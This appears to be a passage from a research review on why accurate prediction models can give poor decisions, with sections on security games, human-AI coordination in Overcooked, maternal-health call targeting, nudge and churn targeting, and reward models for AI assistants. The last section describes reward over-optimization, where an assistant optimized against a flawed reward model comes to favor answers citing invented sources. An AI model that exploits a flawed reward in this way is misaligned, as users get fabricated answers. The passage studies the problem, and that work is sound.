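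A defender has one guard and three targets that matter to it equally. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A perfectly rational attacker multiplies each target's value by the chance that it is unguarded, and strikes the target with the highest product. If the guard spends half the time at each of the first two targets, the product is 0.2 for all three. By convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, so it strikes one of the first two targets and succeeds half the time. The table adds numbers for an estimate very close to the truth.

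| Estimated values | Distance from the truth | Guard's time at each target | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 50% |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.24 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 50% |
| 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 | 0.024 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 53% |

The second estimate gives the third target no value but still leads to the best defense. The third estimate has a tenth of the error, but using it shifts some of the guard's time away from the targets the attacker will strike.

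Estimates with the same error can lead to very different results. Suppose an attacker values two targets at 0.7 and 0.3. One defender estimates these values as 0.8 and 0.2, and a second estimates 0.6 and 0.4. Each divides the guard's time in proportion to its estimates, which is the best plan if the estimates are right. Against the first defender, the attacker strikes the second target and succeeds 80% of the time. Against the second defender, the attacker strikes the first target and succeeds 40% of the time. But if the defender's losses equal the attacker's values, the first defender does better, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, compared with 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the second.

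### Attackers who are not perfectly rational

Real attackers don't always choose the best target. The quantal response model assumes that they choose better targets more often:

probability of attacking target *i* = exp(*λ*(1 − *p*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ) / sum over *j* of exp(*λ*(1 − *p*ⱼ)*u*ⱼ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of time that target *i* has a guard and *u*ᵢ is its value to the attacker. When *λ* is 0, the attacker chooses at random. As *λ* grows, the attacker becomes more rational.

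This changes the result of the three-target example. If the guard splits their time between the first two targets, all three are equally attractive, so a quantal attacker strikes each a third of the time and two-thirds of the attacks succeed. The defense based on the nearly correct estimate makes the third target slightly less attractive than the others. If *λ* is 10, about 65% of attacks succeed, so this defense is now the better of the two. The original example therefore depends on how a perfectly rational attacker breaks a tie, but the two-target result doesn't, and Perrault and colleagues proved that similar losses occur with quantal attackers when *λ* is large.

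For data on real people, they used a variant called subjective utility quantal response, in which

probability of attacking target *i* is proportional to exp(*w* *p*ᵢ + *φ*ᵢ).

The negative number *w* describes how strongly guards deter attackers, and *φ*ᵢ is the target's attractiveness, which a neural network predicts from its features.

The data came from earlier experiments in which people chose which of 8 or 24 targets to attack. Each setting had 44 games, with 30 to 45 recorded attacks per game. Perrault and colleagues compared the two-stage approach with game-focused training, their version of decision-focused learning. The two-stage model predicted attacks better, with 2 to 20% lower cross-entropy (log loss), but it led to worse defenses.

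Each defense's score was its improvement over a defense that treats all targets as equally attractive. With 24 targets, game-focused training achieved up to 66% more improvement than the two-stage approach, when the training data had only one attack per game. With 8 targets, its largest advantage was 33%, when there were 20 training games. The result for 24 targets is fairly solid, since 9 of 11 comparisons were statistically significant. With 8 targets, only 2 of 11 were significant, and one of those favored the two-stage approach, which did better with fewer than ten training games.

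In simulations, game-focused training made larger errors on targets that mattered little to the defender's result and smaller errors on those that mattered most. With more data, the two-stage approach caught up in simulations but not on the human data. Perrault and colleagues point out that people may have responded to things that were not among the model's inputs, such as a target's position on the screen, in which case the model was misspecified.

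However, nobody attacked the new defenses. Perrault and colleagues estimated the attacks from people's responses to the old ones. Suppose that one target has a guard 40% of the time and another 30%, and that people attack the first in 40% of cases and the second in 60%. If *w* is −8, the difference in attractiveness is ln(0.4/0.6) + 8 × 0.1 = 0.39 in favor of the first target. The formula then implies that the first target would draw about 60% of attacks if both had the same protection. If people respond to guards differently than the formula assumes, the estimated results could be wrong. Game-focused training also used this formula in its objective, which may have given it an advantage in the test.

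### When people attacked the new defenses

Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) tested defenses against human attackers in *Beware the Soothsayer*. In their online experiment, 394 people each tried to cross 15 small networks to reach one of three destinations without meeting a guard. Seven defenses came from models of the attacker fitted to earlier players' choices. Ford and colleagues then checked whether the models that predicted attacks better also led to better defenses. They counted accuracy as a reliable guide in a comparison when the correlation between prediction error and the defender's result was below −0.7.

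Accuracy was reliable in only 22% to 24% of network comparisons, depending on the error measure. In data from an earlier 24-target experiment without networks, it was reliable in up to 91%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the earlier experiment compared only two models, so each correlation had to be −1 or 1, and even an irrelevant measure would count as reliable half the time. Most of the network comparisons involved six models, and an irrelevant measure would count as reliable in only about 6% of those. Accuracy was therefore a weak guide in the networks, but probably better than an irrelevant measure.

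The variety of the training data made a large difference. Some models learned from attacks on a cautious defense that, in most networks, left attackers with only three distinct combinations of reward and risk. Others learned from about as many attacks on a more varied defense, and their accuracy was about twice as reliable.

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) offers the explanation that an accuracy score covers only the defenses in the data, while the planner uses the model to choose among all possible defenses. Suppose a ranger has always divided patrols evenly between two sites, and poachers have placed 80% of their snares at the first. A model that predicts 80% for the first site under any patrol plan fits these records perfectly. A ranger who relied on it would move every patrol to the first site, and the poachers would go to the second.

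Sinha and colleagues proved a limit on how far the defender's result can fall short of the best possible one. With high probability,

shortfall ≤ 2√2 *Δ* + (*K* + 1 + 6*K̂*)*ε*.

Here *Δ* grows with prediction error, and *K* and *K̂* limit how sharply the true and predicted attacks change when the defense changes. The distance *ε* must be large enough that a sufficient share of the defenses in the data lie within *ε* of the best defense, and a sufficient share lie within *ε* of the one the model recommends. Better accuracy reduces only the first term. To reduce the second, the defender needs to observe attacks on more varied defenses. Because the best defense is unknown in advance, this may mean trying some that look poor.

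The model that is most accurate in the laboratory may not be the most accurate in the field. Sinha and colleagues tested a flexible model that assumes only that attack probabilities change gradually as the defense changes. It predicted 655 recorded poaching attacks in a Ugandan national park better than subjective utility quantal response did, but it predicted the choices of online players less well. The researchers suggest that the online data set was too small for the flexible model and that poachers may behave in more complicated ways than online players.

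### Partners trained on human data

A wrong model of a partner can do more harm than a wrong model of an opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an AI system that expects a perfect opponent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects a perfect partner and chooses a move that could earn 8 points, but if the person makes a mistake it gets 1, the worst possible result.

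Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a network on half of them to predict a player's next move. They then trained an AI cook with this imitation model as its partner. They trained other AI cooks with copies of themselves (self-play) or with a group of AI cooks that were learning at the same time.

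Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of AI cook. The cook trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than the other two types. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. The self-play cooks had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, so they waited for a person who had started filling the other.

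The imitation model also predicted people's moves in these games much better than the self-play cooks' behavior did, so in this comparison the more accurate model was the better training partner. Training with the imitation model helped less in two kitchens, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because the model was very poor there.

Errors in the imitation model did more harm when an AI cook used it to plan. In simulations, this planner worked with a second imitation model, fitted to the other half of the recordings, in place of a person. The planner got stuck in loops, but it did well when it had the correct model of its partner.

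### Partners trained without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a better partner without human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 cooks separately through self-play and saves each one at the beginning, partway through and at the end of training. A new cook then practices with all 96 saved versions. These range from incompetent to skilled and have different habits, such as which way they step to let someone pass.

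In a study with 114 people, this cook scored higher than both a self-play cook and one trained with an imitation model, and people strongly preferred it. It also did better when its partner was an imitation model of a person, although it had never practiced with one. When the unskilled partners were removed, leaving only those saved at the end of training, the average number of soups delivered alongside the imitation model fell from 10.6 to 4.7. As in the highway simulations, practice partners that didn't resemble people produced the better policy, and here it also worked with real people.

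The cook trained on human data practiced with a single imitation model, while the other practiced with 96 partners. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of human data from that of partner variety, and it doesn't show that human data is useless. Strouse and colleagues also had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half of them for the imitation model, less than a third of what Carroll and colleagues used.

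Later experiments with people also support varied practice. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a cook to work with partners that follow different conventions. Of the AI cooks tested, only this one scored significantly higher with people than an expert human partner did. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), practice with varied and deliberately imperfect partners produced a cook that worked well with 40 human players. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) compared a newer kind of AI cook with self-play cooks. Teams with the newer cook scored higher in all but one kitchen, and most people preferred it. Since self-play is a weak standard, this result doesn't show whether human data would have helped more.

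### What the practice partners contribute

Carroll and colleagues had considered whether practicing with the imitation model helped because it behaves less predictably than a self-play cook, and so exposes the AI cook to more situations, rather than because it resembles people. They thought this unlikely, partly because cooks that practiced with a group of other AI cooks did no better than self-play cooks. But the cooks in the group had learned together and may have developed similar habits.

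Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that when AI cooks fail with unfamiliar partners in the original game, it is mainly because they have practiced in too few situations. This supports the alternative explanation. It also means that success in Overcooked is weak evidence that an AI system can coordinate with people in harder tasks. Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game in which practicing in every situation isn't enough. In some of its tasks, partners have to work out a shared way of communicating while they play.

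Resemblance to people may still matter in the original game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* found that its cook succeeded partly because it had practiced in more situations and partly because it had learned conventions that people use. People followed several conventions, and the training had produced more than one of them without any human data.

Training without human data can miss behavior that doesn't improve the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how Fictitious Co-Play fails with a person who prefers to make tomato soup. Its practice partners, trained only to score points, never make that soup, so the AI cook doesn't learn to help. Recordings of people could reveal such a preference. Human data can also provide variety. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on recorded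 games and uses it to generate many different practice partners.

A fair comparison of these methods would give each AI cook equally varied partners, with and without human data, and test them all with people. Such tests are usually small. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) recruited 40 people, who played six rounds each. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73 and assigned each to one of two kitchens, so each of its six methods had only about 36 games per kitchen. It also asked people whether the AI cook had adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them, because a team can score well even if the person dislikes the partner.

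## Field trials and live services

Field trials test models on people in their ordinary lives, where a wrong prediction can mean someone misses help that would have worked. Verma and colleagues note that decision-focused learning has done well in simulations but has had little field testing. One exception is SAHELI, the system that draws up ARMMAN's weekly list of women to phone.

### How SAHELI ranks women for calls

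ARMMAN's mMitra program sends each woman a recorded message of one or two minutes every week, matched to the stage of her pregnancy or the age of her baby. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line. In April 2022, SAHELI began choosing which women health workers would phone, and it had served more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in 2025.

SAHELI's model has two states, listening and not listening. It predicts the four probabilities introduced earlier from details such as a woman's age, education, income and stage of pregnancy. Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once is computationally infeasible, so SAHELI gives each woman a separate score called the Whittle index.

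To define the index, imagine that the planner earns a bonus for every week in which it does not call a particular woman. Her index is the smallest bonus that makes not calling her as good as calling her. The more a call would achieve, the larger the bonus has to be, so health workers phone the women with the highest indexes. With two states, the definition reduces to

index = *γ* × (chance of listening after a call − chance without a call) × *D*,

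where *γ* is a discount factor and *D* is the value of having her listening instead of not listening, in discounted weeks. If calls make no difference to women who are already listening, then for a woman who is not,

*D* = 1/(1 − *γ*(*r* − *q*)),

where *r* is the chance that she keeps listening once she has resumed and *q* is the chance that she resumes without a call. The table applies this to three invented women who are not listening, with *γ* = 0.9.

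| | Resumes without a call | Resumes after a call | Keeps listening | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Second woman | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Third woman | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first woman is the most likely to stay away, but she ranks last because a call would rarely change that. The third ranks below the second because she would soon stop listening again.

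Some errors in these probabilities are harmless. If a model overstates all three of the second woman's probabilities by 0.10, her index stays at 0.28 because it depends only on the differences between them. Another model might predict 0.45 without a call and 0.50 after one. Its errors of 0.05 and 0.10 are no larger, but they lower her index to 0.07 and move her from first place to last.

### Training the model through the index

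The two-stage version of SAHELI minimizes log loss on past records. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) used records of 7,668 women from a seven-week study. About 20% of the women received a call during the study, so roughly 3% of the recorded weeks included one. Log loss weights every week equally, so a model can score well while estimating the effect of a call badly.

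Decision-focused learning instead adjusts the model's parameters *ω* to increase the estimated amount of listening. The gradient is a product of four rates:

d listening/d*ω* = (d listening/d*π*) × (d*π*/d*W*) × (d*W*/d*P*) × (d*P*/d*ω*).

The parameters determine the predicted probabilities *P*, which determine the indexes *W*. The indexes determine the calling policy *π*, which affects how much women listen.

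Two of these rates are hard to calculate. The second is zero almost everywhere, as with the driver's choice of route, so during training Wang and colleagues replaced the strict list with a soft one, in which each woman's probability of getting a call rises smoothly with her index. The third is hard because computers normally find the index by repeated search, which has no gradient. But the index found this way also solves a small set of linear equations, three in the two-state case, whose coefficients come from the predicted probabilities. Differentiating these equations gives the third rate. For the second woman in the table, raising the predicted chance of listening after a call by 0.01 raises her index by 0.014.

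Calculating the first rate requires estimating how much women would have listened under a different call list. In the records, ARMMAN called women in a fixed order. The training method gives more weight to weeks when the recorded decision to call or not call matches the new policy. Its objective is therefore estimated from past data, and the estimate has errors.

Wang and colleagues tested the two-stage and decision-focused models on records held back from training, in groups of 639 women with 18 calls a week. The two-stage model had the lower log loss, but its call list led to only about 15 more messages heard over seven weeks than making no calls, roughly the same as a random list. The decision-focused list led to about 50 more than making no calls. The decision-focused model also did better in a simulator built from the records.

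The two models also selected different women. Those on the decision-focused list had an average gestational age of 17 weeks, compared with 24 on the two-stage list, and only about 3% had already given birth, compared with 13%. About 53% had enrolled through a hospital, compared with 30%. Income and education did not differ significantly. These comparisons come from a simulation on earlier program data, so they don't show whom health workers called in the later trial.

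In Wang and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the advantage of decision-focused learning shrank as the number of records grew. They explain that with enough data, the two-stage model's probabilities and indexes are both close to the truth. An organization with plenty of data may therefore do nearly as well with the simpler two-stage method.

### The trial of 9,000 women

An earlier pilot had shown that a model trained for accuracy could be useful. It randomly divided 23,003 women among three groups for seven weeks. One group got calls chosen by this two-stage model, one got calls in a fixed order, and one got no calls. Compared with no calls, the model's choices reduced drops in engagement by 32% (*p* = 0.044), while calling in a fixed order reduced them by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The comparison between the two calling methods was inconclusive (*p* = 0.098).

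The next trial compared the two training methods. Verma and colleagues randomly assigned 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000. One group got no live calls, and in each of the others, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks. All the women continued to receive the automated messages. The researchers counted one drop for each week that a woman who had been listening at the start was not listening, and subtracted one for each week that a woman who had not been listening at the start was. The no-call group had 1,765 drops.

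| Training method | Drops prevented | Reduction | Calls per drop prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 9.9 |
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 3.2 |

The reported 31% fits only if 560 is the difference in drops between decision-focused learning and the no-call group. The 2026 account's wording could also mean the difference between the two methods, but decision-focused learning would then have prevented 741 drops, or 42%. *Case Study*, an earlier summary of the trial by Verma, Mate and colleagues, also reports that decision-focused learning prevented about 200% more drops than previous methods, which matches 560 drops prevented against 181.

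Their analysis after the trial found that high predictive accuracy was not enough to produce a good call list. The decision-focused model was better at identifying which women to call, and it correctly predicted the probabilities that contributed most to the result.

Both models predict what happens with and without a call, and both use the same index, so the trial isolates the effect of the training method better than a comparison between unrelated systems would. But the size and certainty of the advantage depend on the statistical analysis, which is unusually difficult here.

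### How certain is the result?

Ordinary statistical tests assume that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. That assumption fails when the number of calls is fixed, because whether a woman gets a call depends on how she ranks against others in her group. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) developed methods for this situation and applied them to the trial.

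The original analysis compared everyone in a calling group with everyone in the no-call group. Of the 3,000 women in each calling group, 1,200 never got a call, so their behavior added noise but no information about the calls. Boehmer and colleagues instead compared the women who got calls with the women in the no-call group whom the same model would have chosen. In simulated trials, this made the confidence intervals about a third as wide.

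Even this method did not show that two-stage calls had a positive effect on average. For decision-focused calls, the lower end of the 95% interval was about zero. The results were clearer for women who got calls early. Decision-focused calls had a significant positive effect on women called in the first week, and on those called in the first two, three, four or five weeks. The effect of two-stage calls made in the first weeks was significant only after adjusting for differences between the groups. Extending the observation period from 10 weeks to 25 strengthened some of these findings, so the effects of a call seem to last.

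Because these tests compare each method with no calls, one method can pass and the other fail even when the difference between them could be due to chance. The trial's results favor decision-focused learning, but the threefold advantage is therefore a rough estimate. The pilot's two-stage list reduced drops by 32%, about as much as the decision-focused list did in the later trial, which is another reason for caution. The two studies differed in their populations and in how many women got calls, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

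The large number of calls probably made the two methods look more alike. Each calling group phoned 60% of its women, and any two lists that each include 60% of the same group must share at least a third of their names. Boehmer and colleagues explain that the trial included so many calls because the original analysis had very little statistical power with fewer. Their method of analysis would allow a cheaper trial with fewer calls, where the choice of whom to call would matter more.

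### From listening to health

A later study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), examined whether the calls changed health behavior as well as listening. It randomly assigned 34,453 women in three cohorts to calls chosen by the decision-focused model or to no calls. Listening fell by 8.5% in the no-call group and rose by 3.6% among the women who got calls. The study had no two-stage group, so it doesn't add evidence about which training method is better.

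Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to then asked her 23 questions about her health and her baby. The table shows the three results that Dasgupta and colleagues highlight, from the first two cohorts.

| Question | No calls | Calls | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
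| Gave an expected answer about the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three differences as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With 23 questions, about one would pass that threshold by chance even if the calls had no effect. They found no significant difference between the groups in the third cohort, and suggest that these women had less to gain because they were already listening more.

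The survey comparison is also only partly randomized. The model listed 4,495 women in each group, but in the calling group the researchers kept only the 3,469 who answered the health worker's call. They couldn't exclude the women in the other group who would not have answered. Women who answer calls may also be more likely to take their tablets. The researchers matched women with similar Whittle indexes, which reduces differences the model can detect but not others. The health results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the random assignment alone would suggest.

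### Who is at risk and whom an action helps

SAHELI ranks women by what a call would change. Many organizations instead help the people they consider most at risk. These are different quantities:

risk = chance of a bad outcome without the action,

effect = chance of a bad outcome without the action − chance with it.

Organizations can train a risk model cheaply and conveniently on ordinary records from before a program began. But those records don't show what would have happened if someone had intervened, so even a perfect risk model can't identify who would benefit unless benefit is related to risk.

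A large experiment on student aid tested that relationship. American college students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. The City University of New York and the behavioral-science organization ideas42 sent text and email reminders to randomly chosen students who had not yet renewed. In 2017, the experiment covered 25,167 students at three community colleges, half of whom got reminders. By the June 30 deadline, 43% of the students who got reminders had applied, compared with 37% of those who did not.

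*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used these data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could remind only half of the students. Because reminders were assigned at random, any rule for choosing students would have picked some who got one and some who didn't. Comparing the outcomes of these two groups gives an estimate of the reminder's effect on the students the rule picked. The researchers tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to create it. The estimates therefore rest on randomized evidence, although the colleges never used these rules.

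| Rule for choosing half of the students | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of applying | Less than 33% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Largest effect, estimated directly | 68% |
| Largest effect, estimated from the predicted chance of applying | 75% |

Reminding the students most at risk of missing the deadline did considerably worse than choosing at random. The opposite rule, which starts with the students most likely to apply, did well. Athey and colleagues suggest that reminders work best on students who are already close to applying. Some of the others had dropped out of college, and reminders had less effect on them.

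The first and last rules in the table use the same kind of forecast, which predicts who would apply without a reminder. The first rule failed because of how the planner used that forecast. Greater accuracy would not have fixed the rule, and might have made it worse by identifying unresponsive students more reliably.

The last rule assumes that a reminder adds a fixed amount *β* to the log-odds of applying:

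ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + *β*,

where *p*₀ is the chance of applying without a reminder and *p*₁ is the chance with one. If *β* is 0.3, a reminder raises a 5% chance by 1.6 percentage points, a 50% chance by 7.4 points and a 95% chance by 1.2 points. The rule therefore favors students in the middle.

This simple formula did better than a causal forest, a flexible method that estimates each student's effect directly. Students' chances of applying are easy to predict, but effects are small and noisy, so estimating only *β* from the experiment reduced the noise. Accurate prediction was therefore valuable here, as long as the experiment determined how to use it. In simulations, the causal forest did better when effects varied widely between students.

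The direct estimates were inaccurate but useful. When the causal forest predicted a 10-point difference between two groups' effects, the real difference was typically between 5.5 and 8 points. Exaggerating the differences does no harm if the students are still in roughly the right order.

The table counts every additional application equally. A college might prefer to help students who are unlikely to apply, even if fewer students apply in total. The college might also give them a different kind of help, since a text message seems to do little for them.

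### Customers who may leave

Companies that sell subscriptions face the same choice when they decide which customers to send a retention offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to show that the customers most likely to leave are not necessarily the best ones to target. According to Athey and colleagues, targeting customers by their risk of leaving did considerably worse than targeting them by the estimated effect of the offer.

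Contacting customers can even make them more likely to leave. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an experiment in which a company recommended cheaper plans to some customers. Within three months, 10% of the customers who got a recommendation had left, compared with 6% of those who didn't. A risk model can't predict this effect, because it predicts only what customers will do if left alone.

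Targeting customers by risk can still succeed. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomized trial in which a telecommunications company planned calls to some of the customers it considered likely to leave. This reduced the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%, which means it kept about one in nine of those who would have left. The trial doesn't show whether these were the best customers to call, because that would require comparing the effect on them with the effect on customers at lower risk.

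*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* applies a form of decision-focused learning to this problem. It trains a model on a profit-based loss, so that errors about valuable customers count for more, and ranks customers by how much an offer would change their behavior. In two field experiments, campaigns using this method were significantly more profitable than those using competing models. The method differs from ordinary risk targeting in both what it predicts and how it weights errors, so the gain doesn't show how much each change contributed. Both models in the SAHELI trial predicted the effect of a call, which makes that trial more informative on this point.

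Learning whom an offer will help may take more than one experiment. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) studied repeated marketing experiments and found that about 80% of the gains from targeting came from differences in responsiveness that customers' observable characteristics didn't reveal. A company can detect these differences by observing how the same customers respond over time. An organization that contacts each person only once, as in SAHELI's trial, has to rely on what it already knows about them.

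### Offline scores and live results

Large websites can test models on live users far more often than a health program can. They usually begin with an offline score, which measures how well a model predicts past behavior, and then run a randomized test that gives some users the new model and others the old one. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) summarizes a paper by Bernardi and colleagues about the travel site Booking.com. One of the paper's main lessons is that a model's performance is not the same as business performance.

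Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduces the paper's central chart. Each point compares a new model with an existing one that had proved valuable in a randomized test. One axis shows the change in the offline score, such as how well the model ranked options, and the other the change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book. The chart covers 23 pairs of models (46 in total) and shows no correlation between the two changes.

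Each business result comes from a randomized test, but the relationship across the 23 pairs is observational, because engineers chose which models to build and test. With 23 pairs, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, so offline scores may still have some predictive value. Because the existing models were all good enough to succeed, the chart provides little evidence about whether offline scores can identify bad models. Bernardi and colleagues reasonably treat the offline score as a health check.

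Motohashi lists several possible reasons for the mismatch. A model may already be close to the limit of what better predictions can achieve. Users may find very accurate recommendations unsettling. Or a model may become too good at a substitute goal, such as getting clicks, without helping anyone find a place to stay. These explanations need separate tests, because the chart alone doesn't show which ones apply.

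Speed also matters, as it did for the driving planners. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages, significantly fewer visitors made a booking. A more accurate but slower model can therefore lose more bookings than it gains.

Airbnb's experience with its search rankings was more favorable to offline scores. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) reports that both the main offline score and the number of bookings improved as the company moved to neural networks. But both could improve over several years even if the offline score were a poor guide to bookings in any single comparison. After several failed attempts, the first neural network that Airbnb put into service made no difference to bookings.

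A live test can also miss a real improvement. In an example from Motohashi, an existing model is right for 80% of users. A new model corrects the errors for 10% of users but makes new errors for another 5%, so the two models give different results for only 15% of users. If the new model raises bookings among those users by 2 percentage points, the average over all users rises by 0.3 points. Booking.com therefore compares only the users for whom the models disagree. Boehmer and colleagues gained precision in a similar way by leaving out the women whom SAHELI would not have called.

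## Reward models and simulated users in the training of AI assistants

Like Booking.com's engineers, developers of AI assistants can score a model offline much faster than they can test it in practice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about 8 minutes to score a typical reward model on their benchmark, but two days on 16 processors to train one assistant with that model. Many developers also train assistants against user simulators. Whether greater accuracy produces a better assistant is a separate question for reward models and for simulators.

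### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from records in which someone saw two answers to the same prompt and chose one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns its scores for the two answers, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a predicted preference:

probability of choosing the first answer = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Training minimizes log loss, which for one pair is

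ln(1 + exp(*r*_rejected − *r*_chosen)).

The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if the person chose the second. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. RewardBench 2 uses a harder test for most of its 1,865 prompts, with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

Developers then optimize the assistant against the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes *N* answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It maximizes

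average score − *λ* × KL(trained assistant ‖ original assistant),

where the KL divergence measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point and *λ* sets the penalty for moving.

### Why typical pairs say little about extreme answers

Suppose that 99% of an assistant's answers to a question vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1. The other 1% cite an invented source and are worth 0. Reward model A ranks the ordinary answers perfectly but scores the answers with invented sources above all of them. Reward model B gives the answers with invented sources the lowest score, but it sorts the ordinary answers into only ten quality bands and ranks them at random within each band. Given a random pair of answers, A picks the better one 98% of the time and B 95%. The table shows the average quality of the answer that each model selects.

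| Answers to choose from | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Among 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one cites an invented source, and A always selects such an answer when there is one. Random pairs rarely include one, so this error barely lowers A's accuracy on them. B makes more errors, but only when comparing answers of similar quality.

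Training an assistant against an imperfect reward model can first improve its results and then make them worse, a pattern called over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and optimizing against other reward models. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the optimized assistant moved away from the original. At a given distance from the original, adding a penalty on that distance (the KL penalty) during reinforcement learning raised the score on the imperfect reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score.

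Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that

gain in true quality ≤ *σ*√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

Here *σ* is the spread of true quality, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that an answer is relevant to the prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this ceiling. If *p* is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%.

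Their experiments covered that range, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*, so more preference data led to better answers, but with steeply diminishing returns. The experiments used no human judges.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. In a simple case where each answer has its own adjustable weight, training changes that weight at a rate of

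probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

Suppose an assistant gives a good answer half the time and a poor one half the time. If a reward model scores them 1 and 0, the good answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both models rank the answers correctly, but the second trains the assistant 50 times more slowly. This can happen when a reward model uses most of its scoring range to separate answers the assistant would never give.

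Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of scores over the assistant's own answers the reward variance. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

reward variance^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest.

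In their main experiment, the researchers trained an assistant with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong reward model as the ground truth. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the assistant's answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public data set. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order.

| Training data from the assistant's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on its own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
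|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The assistant improved much more slowly when trained on the squeezed scores than when trained with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the assistant's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

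The sixth reward model accounts for much of this contrast. Among the other five, accuracy on the assistant's own answers gives exactly the same ranking as reward variance, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers gives almost the reverse ranking.

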